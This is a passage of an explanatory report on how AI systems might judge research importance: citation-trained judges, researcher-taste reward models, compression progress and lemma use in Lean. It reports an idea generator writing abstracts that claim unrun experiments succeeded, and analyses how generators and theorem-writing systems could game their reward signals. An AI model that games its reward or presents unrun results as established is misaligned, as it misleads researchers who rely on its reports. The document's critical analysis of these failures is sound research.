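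Tong and colleagues ran two further tests, one comparing papers linked to the same computer scientist and the other comparing papers whose titles and abstracts were very similar in meaning. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. The judge must therefore have learned more than which authors and broad topics attract citations, although these may still account for some of its accuracy.

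### Rewarding ideas with the judge

Tong and colleagues then trained an idea generator, Scientific Thinker. Given the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper, it writes eight follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. The four-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge compares every idea with the other seven, and an idea's reward is the share of those comparisons it wins.

To evaluate the generator, they had three language models vote between its ideas and those the same model produced before training. The trained 30B generator won 81.5% of the time on 200 papers. When the judge used during training hadn't been trained on citations, the generator won 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement over 50% didn't depend on teaching the judge about citations. Against ideas from the three voting models, the generator won 54.2% of the time on average, but it lost to Gemini 3 Pro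 more often than it won.

Nobody carried out any of the ideas, and no person rated them in these comparisons. The voters judged which of two papers would have more citations, and the generator had been rewarded in training for winning that same comparison. The voters picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, but that is weak evidence about generated ideas, which have no citation record, so their scores are extrapolations from finished papers.

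One of the generated ideas shows why that extrapolation is risky. The starting paper had found that a common form of reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. Scientific Thinker generated an abstract that proposed an extra reward for unusual attempts and reported that experiments had confirmed the benefit, but nobody had run those experiments. In a real paper's abstract, a reported success usually means that somebody spent months on the work and got a result worth publishing, whereas a model can generate the same sentence without any experiment having been run.

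### Predicting citations without the results

Predicting citations is harder when the judge can't see the results. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025) ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gathered citations in their first 15 months. They had a language model extract each paper's core idea without its results, then asked other models to compare the ideas in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, whether the prompt asked which project a researcher should pursue or which would gather citations fastest.

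When Gemini 2.5 Pro read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the actual citation ranking. This suggests that some of the information that helps predict a paper's citations is available only after the work is done. The papers were all on one narrow subject, so the models couldn't do well by picking the more popular topic.

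Mahajan and colleagues call this an early result and suspect that citation speed is a flawed measure, partly because papers may be cited faster when their authors are well known or have access to computing. They conclude that the models don't have superhuman taste, but they had no human scores for comparison, so people might have done just as badly. The models they tested are also about a year old.

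### Learning one researcher's taste

A judge can also learn from one person's ratings. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 400 requests for research ideas and had five language models each write one idea per request. Two PhD researchers and three other language models then rated all 2,000 ideas. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of these five raters to predict that rater's scores.

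The two researchers had fairly similar tastes. A reward model trained on either one's ratings correctly ordered about 75% of the other's pairs. Models trained on ratings from three language models did much worse on the second researcher's pairs, at 62%, 53% and 46%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Part of the difference may be because these models also received a literature review. Still, a developer who wanted ideas that this researcher would value could not simply have used ratings from one of the three language models in place of a researcher's.

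Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train an eight-billion-parameter idea generator. The two researchers preferred its ideas to GPT-4.1's in 36 of 60 comparisons. If they had no preference, a result at least this good would happen about 8% of the time, so it is encouraging but not conclusive. GPT-4.1 is also an old model now.

These ratings measure how much a researcher likes an idea, which may have little to do with how much the result would matter. Citations at least come from many researchers, who chose to mention a paper after it was written.

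### What citations measure

People cite papers for many reasons, only some of which have to do with importance. One of Tong and colleagues' test pairs matched a tool for extracting structured information with Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5. Scientific Judge correctly picked the Gemini report, and its reasoning mentioned Google's brand and the media attention such reports get. Researchers who use Gemini will cite the report whether or not they learned a new idea from it.

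Topic popularity affects citation counts in a similar way. Suppose every paper cites 20 papers from the previous year on the same topic. If the number of papers stays constant, an average paper gets 20 citations. If the number doubles each year, an average paper gets 40, because twice as many papers cite each year's work. Papers in the growing topic look twice as influential, although they may be no better. Growth can signal importance, since researchers move towards problems they think matter, but they also move towards fashions and funding. Matching pairs by category removes only part of this effect, because a category such as machine learning contains both growing and shrinking topics.

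Scientific Thinker can't show whether a citation reward would lead a system to unpopular but important topics. Its generator starts from highly cited papers, so it is only given topics that already have people's attention.

Delay is a better-documented problem. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, compared how novel and conventional papers gathered citations. In a VoxEU article, they report results for about 1.06 million papers from 2001. They counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and scored it higher if those journals covered more distant subjects. Only 11% of papers made any new combination. They called papers with scores in the top 1% of their field highly novel.

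They then looked at which papers were among the 1% most cited in their field:

| Time since publication | Highly novel papers | Moderately novel papers |
|---|---|---|
| Under three years | less likely to be top cited | less likely to be top cited |
| From the fourth year | more likely to be top cited | still less likely until about the fifth year |
| From the ninth year | more likely, with a growing lead | more likely to be top cited |

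After 14 years, the odds that a highly novel paper had become one of these big hits were 40% higher than for a comparable conventional paper. If a conventional paper has a 1% chance, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance. Most of the highly novel papers still don't become big hits, but a measure that stops after two or three years would rank them as a group below conventional papers when they should rank above.

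The extra citations came from other fields. Within their own fields, novel papers were no more likely to be among the most cited. This is a reason to prefer total citation counts to the opinions of specialists in one field, who may never see how outsiders use a paper. Novel papers also appear to have trouble getting into prominent journals, since the journals that published them had impact factors 18% lower.

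New combinations of cited journals are a rough measure of novelty. A paper can cite journals that rarely appear together without containing new ideas, and a new proof of a famous conjecture might cite only the usual journals. The delay in citations is still a serious problem for a judge trained on early counts, because waiting for later counts means training on older papers.

### A preference for incremental work

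Scientific Judge's training data include papers of many ages, so some of its labels reflect much more than two years of citations. Its input also includes the current date and the publication dates of real papers. In principle it could learn that novel papers gather citations slowly at first and overtake conventional ones later. But when it compares generated ideas, the instructions include no dates, only a direction to assume that both papers appeared at the same time. They don't specify whether it should predict citations after one year or after twenty.

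Tong and colleagues could specify twenty years and train the judge on papers old enough to have a citation record that long. But most of today's machine learning topics didn't exist when those papers were published, so the judge would have to apply what it learned from old topics to new ones.

Rewarding the judge for correct answers creates a separate bias toward safe ideas, even if the citation counts are perfect. For example, a safe idea might be certain to get 20 citations, while a risky one has a 90% chance of getting 5 and a 10% chance of getting 1,000. Tong and colleagues define potential impact as expected citations, so the risky idea is better by their definition, with 104.5 to the safe idea's 20. But the safe idea gets more citations nine times out of ten, and their training rewards the judge for naming the likelier winner, so the judge should always choose the safe idea. The training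 also rewards the generator for winning these comparisons.

This bias is against risky research, which isn't always novel, but novel research does seem to be riskier. Wang and colleagues found that citations to highly novel papers varied 15% more than citations to conventional ones. This difference is modest, so the bias would probably be modest for ordinary papers too, but it could be severe for rare breakthroughs. Training the judge to predict the number of citations, or giving more weight to pairs with large citation gaps, would reduce the bias.

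The reasons language models gave for preferring Scientific Thinker's ideas favour work that is easy to adopt. In the example about unusual attempts, one voter said that researchers adopt and cite changes to a reward function more readily than methods that require retraining a model. In another case, a voter praised an idea for fitting current research trends. These are reasonable predictions about citations, but they would also favour small changes to popular methods.

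Some evidence points the other way. In a third example, Gemini 3 Pro voted against an idea because it seemed incremental. The more novel papers in Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans's study also averaged more citations, so a judge trained on citations may learn to favor some kinds of novelty. But both those averages and Tong and colleagues' training pairs leave out failed projects.

A citation judge would probably favor accessible work on growing topics over ideas that usually fail but occasionally change a field. No experiment has tested this directly. One test would be to collect pairs of papers in which one had more citations after three years and the other had more after fourteen, and see which the judge picks.

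### What an imperfect signal is worth

A judge that is often wrong can still help when there are many candidates to choose from. In a simple model of how much it helps, each candidate has a true importance and a score from the judge. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is r.

The judge orders a pair correctly when the candidate with the higher score is also the more important one. The difference in score and the difference in importance have the same correlation r, and for normal variables the chance that they have the same sign is

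q = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

Solving for r gives

r = sin(π(q − 1/2)).

A judge that gets 60% of pairs right therefore has a correlation of sin(18°), or 0.31. The highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected importance of the candidate with that score is 0.31 × 2.5, or about 0.8 standard deviations above average. The table gives this expected importance for other accuracies and numbers of candidates.

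| Pairwise accuracy q | Correlation r | Best-scored of 10 | Best-scored of 100 | Best-scored of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.90 | 1.47 | 1.91 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.24 | 2.03 | 2.62 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.46 | 2.38 | 3.08 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

An accuracy of 60% is realistic. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs of AI safety proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

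At 60% pairwise accuracy, the best-scored of 100 candidates has roughly a one-in-five chance of being less important than average. It has about a 5% chance of being in the top 1%, compared with 1% for a random choice. Scoring 1,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the expected importance of the best-scored one by less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

The benefit is larger if importance is very unevenly spread. Suppose each standard deviation multiplies the value of an answer by about 7.4. The best-scored of 100 candidates would then be worth four times the average if the judge is 60% accurate, and 32 times the average if the judge is perfect. So a weak signal can be well worth using, although a better one would help much more.

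### Accuracy on easy pairs

This formula needs the accuracy on pairs drawn at random. Scientific Judge's 82.7% comes from a test that kept only pairs with a large gap in citations, which are easier to order, so it would be a mistake to use that figure in the formula and report the resulting correlation of 0.86.

The effect can be large. In the same model, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 orders 67% of random pairs correctly. Among pairs whose true values differ by at least two standard deviations (about one in six), the same judge orders about 85% correctly. Putting that 85% into the formula would give a correlation of about 0.9 and an expected value for the best-scored of 100 candidates of 2.2 standard deviations above average, when the right figure is 1.25.

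The rule that Scientific Judge must be right in both orders instead lowers the reported accuracy. The two effects may partly cancel out, but nobody can tell how much without results on random pairs. Baig and colleagues also kept only labels that researchers were strongly confident in, so 60% is probably an overestimate for ordinary proposals.

The 82.7% is also accuracy at predicting citations, so the value of the signal depends on how well citations track importance. If the judge's scores correlate with citations at 0.5, citations correlate with importance at 0.5, and the judge's errors are unrelated to importance, then its scores correlate with importance at 0.25. The best-scored of 100 candidates would then be about 0.6 standard deviations above average in importance. Both 0.5 figures are invented, and nobody has measured the correlation between citations and importance.

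### Optimising against the judge

These calculations assume that the candidates come from a source that the judge doesn't influence. Training a generator on the judge's scores breaks that assumption, and the correlation measured on ordinary candidates may not hold for those the generator learns to write.

Suppose the model proposing ideas learns to promise experiments that nobody could run, which raises an idea's score but lowers its true importance by one standard deviation. Before this training, the best-scored of 100 candidates was 0.8 standard deviations more important than the average candidate. Once all 100 include such promises, the best-scored one would be 0.2 standard deviations less important than that earlier average, even though the judge's scores had risen throughout training.

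Gu and colleagues expected this problem. Before their reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in neutral language so that persuasive wording doesn't raise the score. A separate judge subtracts points for faults such as repeating earlier work or, like Scientific Thinker's abstracts, presenting hoped-for outcomes as established results. The researchers then removed these safeguards one at a time and asked GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the three models whose ratings they had used for training, to compare the resulting ideas with the full system's.

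| Part removed | Comparisons won by the full system, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 |
| Learned taste | 51 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 |

Without the quality judge, the generator was still trained to score well on a model of Terra's taste, yet Terra almost always preferred the other ideas. Leaving out the learned taste did much less harm. This suggests that a learned taste score is a poor target by itself, though the comparison doesn't show that training on taste alone made the ideas worse than the untrained generator's. The quality judge is also a language model, and with longer training the generator might learn to exploit its weaknesses too.

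A more cautious approach is to leave the generator untrained and use the judge only to choose among its ideas. Gu and colleagues tried this by having the untrained generator write eight ideas per request and keeping the one with the highest predicted rating. Terra preferred the trained system's ideas to these in 60 of 76 comparisons, exactly as often as it preferred them to a single idea from the untrained generator. Choosing among eight ideas brought no visible benefit, even though the reward model ordered 77% of Terra's pairs correctly and the formula would predict a gain of about one standard deviation. One likely reason is that the 77% was measured on ideas from five very different models, whereas eight ideas from one small model may be almost equally good.

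## Measuring importance by later use

Citations still depend on human judgment. A program can compute other signals directly from what a result makes possible, such as a shorter description of known facts or a shorter proof of another theorem. Of Weinberg's criteria, scientific merit is the closest match for these signals.

### Compression progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a finding is interesting to the extent that it shortens the description of what we already know. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, express this in bits. The description consists of a model, meaning the rules the learner has found, and whatever the model leaves unexplained in the data. Its total length is

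bits for the model + bits for the data, given the model.

Compression progress is the fall in this total once the learner has taken in the finding.

Suppose a physicist has recorded how far an object fell in each of 1,000 timed drops, using 10 bits per distance, or 10,000 bits in all. A law that gives the distance from the time takes 200 bits to write down, and correcting its predictions for measurement error takes 3 bits per drop. The law therefore shortens the record to 3,200 bits, which is 6,800 bits of progress. A table of the 1,000 distances would predict them perfectly, but it takes 10,000 bits, so it makes no progress. A record of 1,000 fair coin flips also allows no progress, because no rule shortens it.

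*Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024) cites early results in learning theory that give a good reason to value compression. They show that a learner that can describe its data in fewer bits will also do better on new data. But the number of bits saved depends on which data the learner keeps. A thousand arrangements of silverware with an equally strong pattern would also save 6,800 bits. Choosing the data is therefore much like choosing the targets for a grounded reward.

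### Predicting progress in advance

Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that a learner can measure its compression progress only after doing the work, but it must decide what to study before then. They therefore define interestingness as expected future compression progress and ask whether past progress predicts it.

The measure uses the shortest program that outputs a particular string within a given running time. The string combines everything the system knows, in compressed form, with the new object. For the first million digits of π, a program that lists the digits is fast but long, while one that calculates them is short but slower. As the time limit rises, shorter programs can finish, so the length of the shortest one falls in steps, each of which is a breakthrough in compression.

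The main theoretical result is that another breakthrough becomes exponentially less likely the longer the system has gone without one. If s is the length of this stagnation, the probability is roughly

2^(−s),

so each further unit of stagnation halves it. The number and size of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter compared with how recent the last one was.

This result depends on which strings the system is likely to meet. It holds if either short strings or strings with short programs are more likely. If at most 20 more bits could be saved, the second assumption predicts about 95 times as much progress as the first. Under a third assumption, which also penalises long running times, the chance of another breakthrough is close to zero.

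The formula is hard to apply to a real problem. The theory measures stagnation on a scale where one more unit can mean an astronomically longer running time. The exponent also has an error term that grows with the logarithm of the string's length. For a string of a million bits, that logarithm is about 20, so we can learn very little from a stagnation of 10 units.

To test the trend at realistic running times, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple programming systems. In the largest test, they ran about 2.3 billion programs for up to 100,000 steps each. Recent progress again predicted further progress, which shows that the trend doesn't depend on impossible running times. However, the objects they studied were the outputs of tiny programs, which may have little in common with research problems.

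A system that used this result to choose research would favour whatever had recently produced a breakthrough. It would tend to avoid a conjecture on which nobody had made progress for decades, although such a conjecture can have a short proof, as Erdős problem 548 turned out to have after more than 60 years. Herrmann and Schmidhuber allow for such exceptions. They expect the whole history of progress to matter in highly structured subjects, and suggest that an experienced system could also use an object's content to predict how far it will compress.

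### Learnable to an observer

Another definition combines surprise with learning. In Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a system is open-ended if an observer finds the things it produces, called artifacts, both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts. The two conditions are:

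- novelty: for every t and every later T, some artifact T′ after T has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T);
- learnability: if t < t′ < T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

For example, an observer who has seen 10 artifacts might have an expected error of 5 on the 20th artifact and 9 on the 40th. This increase fits novelty. If seeing five more artifacts lowers the expected error on the 20th to 4, that decrease fits learnability.

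Hughes and colleagues illustrate the need for both novelty and learnability with a television that shows random noise. An observer can learn the pattern of the noise, but then nothing new appears. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary channels, the observer keeps seeing new things, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

A solve rate describes one problem at one time, whereas this kind of learnability depends on whether seeing more artifacts improves an observer's predictions. The coin-flip question has an ideal solve rate, but seeing more flips doesn't help an observer predict the next one. A theorem that the solver has never proved earns no learnability reward, but it can belong to a learnable sequence if the earlier theorems make it less surprising. The observer can be someone other than the solver, such as a mathematician reading a machine's proofs.

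Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness leaves importance to the observer. The observer chooses the error measure, and with it which features are interesting, based on what they decide is useful to learn about. For example, an observer who cares about silverware could find an endless series of place settings open-ended.

They also describe an agent called AdA, which practised in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants and prioritised those with the most learning potential. Even so, its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of its network.

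### The value of a lemma

Mathematics has proofs to shorten instead of observations to compress. A proof checker such as Lean can record which earlier results each proof uses, and a program can then calculate how much a lemma shortens the proofs that use it.

Suppose ten theorems all depend on the same 60-line argument. If each proof repeats it, the argument takes up 600 lines. If a mathematician proves it once as a lemma and each theorem refers to it in one line, it takes 70 lines and saves 530. In general, a lemma with a proof of L lines, used k times at a cost of c lines per use, saves

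(k − 1)L − kc

lines. With one use, the saving is −1, because the reference adds a line and no repetition disappears.

A lemma can also bring a theorem within reach. Suppose a prover can't find proofs longer than 100 lines, and a theorem's proof takes 140 lines, 60 of which prove a lemma. If the lemma is already available, the prover can cite it in one line, so the proof takes only 81 lines and the prover can find it. The lemma's value then includes the new theorem, not just the lines it saves.

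*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measures how much of the possible saving people achieve. It expands each proof until no lemmas remain, looks for repeated parts, and compares the best possible saving with the saving in the original layout. The figure is 73% for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and 61% for research code written by people. Most lemmas that mathematicians write are general, but the measure detects only exact repetition. If one proof uses a general lemma for the number 6 and another uses it for 10, the expanded proofs differ and the measure doesn't count the saving from the lemma.

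*Peano* (2022) describes an earlier system for formal reasoning that applied a similar test to proof methods. A method counted as useful if it would have helped to solve many past problems. The paper contrasts this with how mathematicians recognised the value of an argument by Erdős that used probability to answer a question that didn't involve chance. That one example was enough to suggest a new method, which mathematicians now use widely. A count of past uses would have given the method a very low score at the start.

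### Looking for compressible mathematics

*Compression is all you need* (2026) proposes compression as a guide for AI systems that explore mathematics. One of its measures gives a high score to a short statement with an enormous proof. Another gives a high score to a statement that becomes much shorter when written with existing definitions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) also advises exploring agents to look for compressible developments, because these are the most likely to be fruitful and explicable.

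A long proof can be routine, though. One theorem in Mathlib states that the Cartan matrix of E₈, a table of numbers, has determinant 1. *Studying proof data with proof theory* found that the fully expanded proof of this short statement has 561,653 parts. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) gives the opposite example, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which takes only a few lines. A ratio of proof length to statement length would rank the E₈ calculation far above Euclid's theorem.

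The advice to stay where compression is possible also resembles a preference for tractable work. *Compression is all you need* says that people do mathematics in such places partly because they suit our minds and our laziness. If an important question lies in an area where nobody has found useful definitions yet, a system following this advice would avoid the question until someone else had found those definitions.

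### Systems that build theories from scratch

In 2024, Poesia and colleagues introduced Minimo, which proposes conjectures from axioms alone and tries to prove them. It trains a neural model on both tasks, without adding new definitions to those it starts with. Gangloff describes its interesting conjectures as those the current prover can barely prove. This criterion measures learnability rather than use, so a conjecture can stop being interesting as the prover improves, even if many later proofs would depend on it.

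*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) comes closer to measuring use. Its agent also begins with axioms and rules of inference, but it stores the theorems it finds and uses them as lemmas in later searches. It discovered tens of thousands of theorems and proved some human-written benchmark problems. Language models also proved more when their prompts included its theorems. This is useful evidence because those models had no part in choosing the theorems.

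Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tried to learn a measure of interestingness instead of choosing one in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*. Their system, FERMAT, begins with a few definitions, such as zero, the successor of a number, and equality. It has nine rules for making new definitions and four for making conjectures, and it passes the conjectures to an automatic prover. For example, one definition rule turns "x times z equals y" into "some z exists such that x times z equals y", which means that x divides y.

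The number of possible definitions grows very quickly, so the system uses a short Python program to score each definition, conjecture or theorem and help it choose which to develop. GPT-4o-mini writes and revises these programs. The system keeps the programs that help it rediscover the most entries from a list of known mathematics within 60 seconds. The list for number theory has 180 entries from an introductory textbook, ranging from simple properties to the Goldbach conjecture. The list for a finite number system has 67.

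The researchers compared the learned programs with older measures from HR, a theory-forming program from 2000. One of HR's five measures, productivity, counts use directly, scoring a concept higher when the system has built more of its other concepts from it. The table shows the average number of list entries rediscovered per run.

| How the system scored concepts | Starting from successor | Starting from arithmetic | Finite number system |
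|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Fewest construction steps | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| HR's five measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| Programs GPT-4o wrote in one attempt | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| Programs improved by search | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| The same, with reusable parts | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Search clearly improved the programs, but the best average is still only about 13% of the 180 entries. The comparison favours the learned programs, because the search selected them for rediscovering entries on the same lists. The main results don't report productivity separately, so they don't show how well counting uses would work alone.

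The learned programs had blind spots. One overrated equality, which is useful early on, and the system then produced many empty or redundant statements. The system also needed the concept of a prime number to reach much of the later theory, but by the time it found primes, it had so many other concepts that it rarely did anything valuable with primes.

Like a grounded reward, Tsoukalas and colleagues' method gives even a brilliant new concept no credit unless it leads to a listed one. But the method can learn which simple concepts lead to known mathematics, and that might help in a neighbouring field.

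### Use compared with mathematicians' choices

In a large library, a simple count of uses can rank a basic rule far above a major theorem. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng et al., 2026) maps 8.4 million dependencies among 308,129 definitions, theorems and other items. The second most used item was the rule that everything equals itself, with 69,580 uses, while the classic Chinese Remainder Theorem wasn't in the top 100. The Lean software had added 74.2% of the dependencies automatically, so much of the count reflects how the software works.

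Gangloff tested whether the theorems used most are also the ones mathematicians single out. He used three markers that a Mathlib theorem had been singled out: its contributors had named it as a main result of its file, it was on a curated list such as "100 theorems", or its description gave it a name. The table shows how often each signal ranks a theorem with a given marker above one in the same area without it. Random guessing would score 50%.

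| Signal | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use in proofs | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Proof length relative to statement | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| All features available once the theorem is proved | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Language model shown the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |

Adding later use to the features available at the start changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. Features that raised a theorem's score included a deep chain of earlier results and a proof that drew on several areas.

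Use may still be a good measure of importance. A main result often ends a line of work, while the lemmas before it are used in many proofs. Mathematicians may also name a theorem because its author was famous or list it because it is easy to teach, as Gangloff acknowledges. But if importance means what mathematicians single out, counting a theorem's uses adds almost no information beyond what is in the theorem and its proof.

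For definitions, however, later use identified the main ones in a file 67.7% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the features available at the start and 54.9% for a language model. Gangloff also tried to predict from the July 2024 version of Mathlib which definitions would be used most in the current version. Once he knew how much people were already using a definition, its form did not improve the prediction. He suggests that an exploring system could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by what it helps to prove.

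### Sharing and inflating credit

Most theorems depend on many earlier results, so a measure of use has to divide the credit among them. Suppose a theorem worth 100 needs both lemma A and lemma B. Removing either one loses the theorem, so a measure based on removal gives each lemma 100, for a total of 200. If instead either lemma is enough, removing just one changes nothing, so both get zero even though the theorem needs one of them. Giving each lemma 50 would fix the total in both cases, but a routine step would get as much credit as a brilliant one.

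*Compression is all you need* suggests passing credit backwards through the network of proofs, from each result to the lemmas it uses, as Google's PageRank algorithm does for links between web pages. A lemma then gets more credit for supporting valuable results than for supporting minor ones. This improves on counting uses, but a trivial fact, such as the rule that everything equals itself, still gets credit because valuable results use it too.

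A system that writes its own theorems can also inflate the credit a lemma receives. If it proves 1,000 trivial variants that each use the 60-line lemma, the number of uses rises from 10 to 1,010 and the calculated saving rises from 530 lines to 59,530. Nobody needed the variants, so the lemma is no more valuable than before.

Counting only the savings in proofs that existed before the lemma would remove this incentive. But if the system also wrote those proofs, it could earn credit, even unintentionally, by making them repetitive and then shortening them. *Studying proof data with proof theory* found that AI-written proofs can be compressed two to four times as much as Mathlib's, so a lemma-finding system could earn a lot of credit for shortening them.

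Credit would be harder to inflate if it came only from problems that others had chosen, such as the benchmark problems in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*. The measure would then be similar to a grounded reward and would depend in the same way on the choice of targets.

Counting use only within a fixed boundary also misses use outside it. *TheoremGraph* (2026) counts dependencies in 25 Lean libraries, including projects on prime numbers, Fermat's Last Theorem and physics. Most dependencies in the smaller libraries point to Mathlib, but one set of counts includes only links within the same library, so a Mathlib lemma would get no credit there for being used in the Fermat project. Wider counts could include these links, but they would still miss an engineer who uses a theorem in a calculation, or a patient who benefits from the result.

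### Records of use in other sciences

Software comes closest to mathematics in recording later use, because packages list the other packages they need. Li and colleagues point out that these lists are weaker evidence than Lean's record of a proof, since a developer can declare a dependency that the program doesn't need. Even in Mathlib, where each import brings in a whole file, the median file uses only 1.6% of what it imports.

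Researchers could keep similar records in the computational parts of the empirical sciences. If an astronomer publishes the code and data for an analysis, a program can trace which catalogues and software the analysis used, and could rerun it without one of them to show what changes. That would measure the use of data and tools better than the use of ideas, because a theory may have led the astronomer to choose the question without appearing in the code.

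Later use is harder to trace in laboratory science. A biologist may use an earlier finding to rule out a bad experiment, and no program can detect an experiment that didn't take place. Compression could in principle measure a law's value wherever there are enough observations, as with the falling object, but people would first have to agree on which observations to compress. For a medical discovery, the most relevant measure might be how many patients recover, but recoveries usually come years later and depend on many other discoveries.
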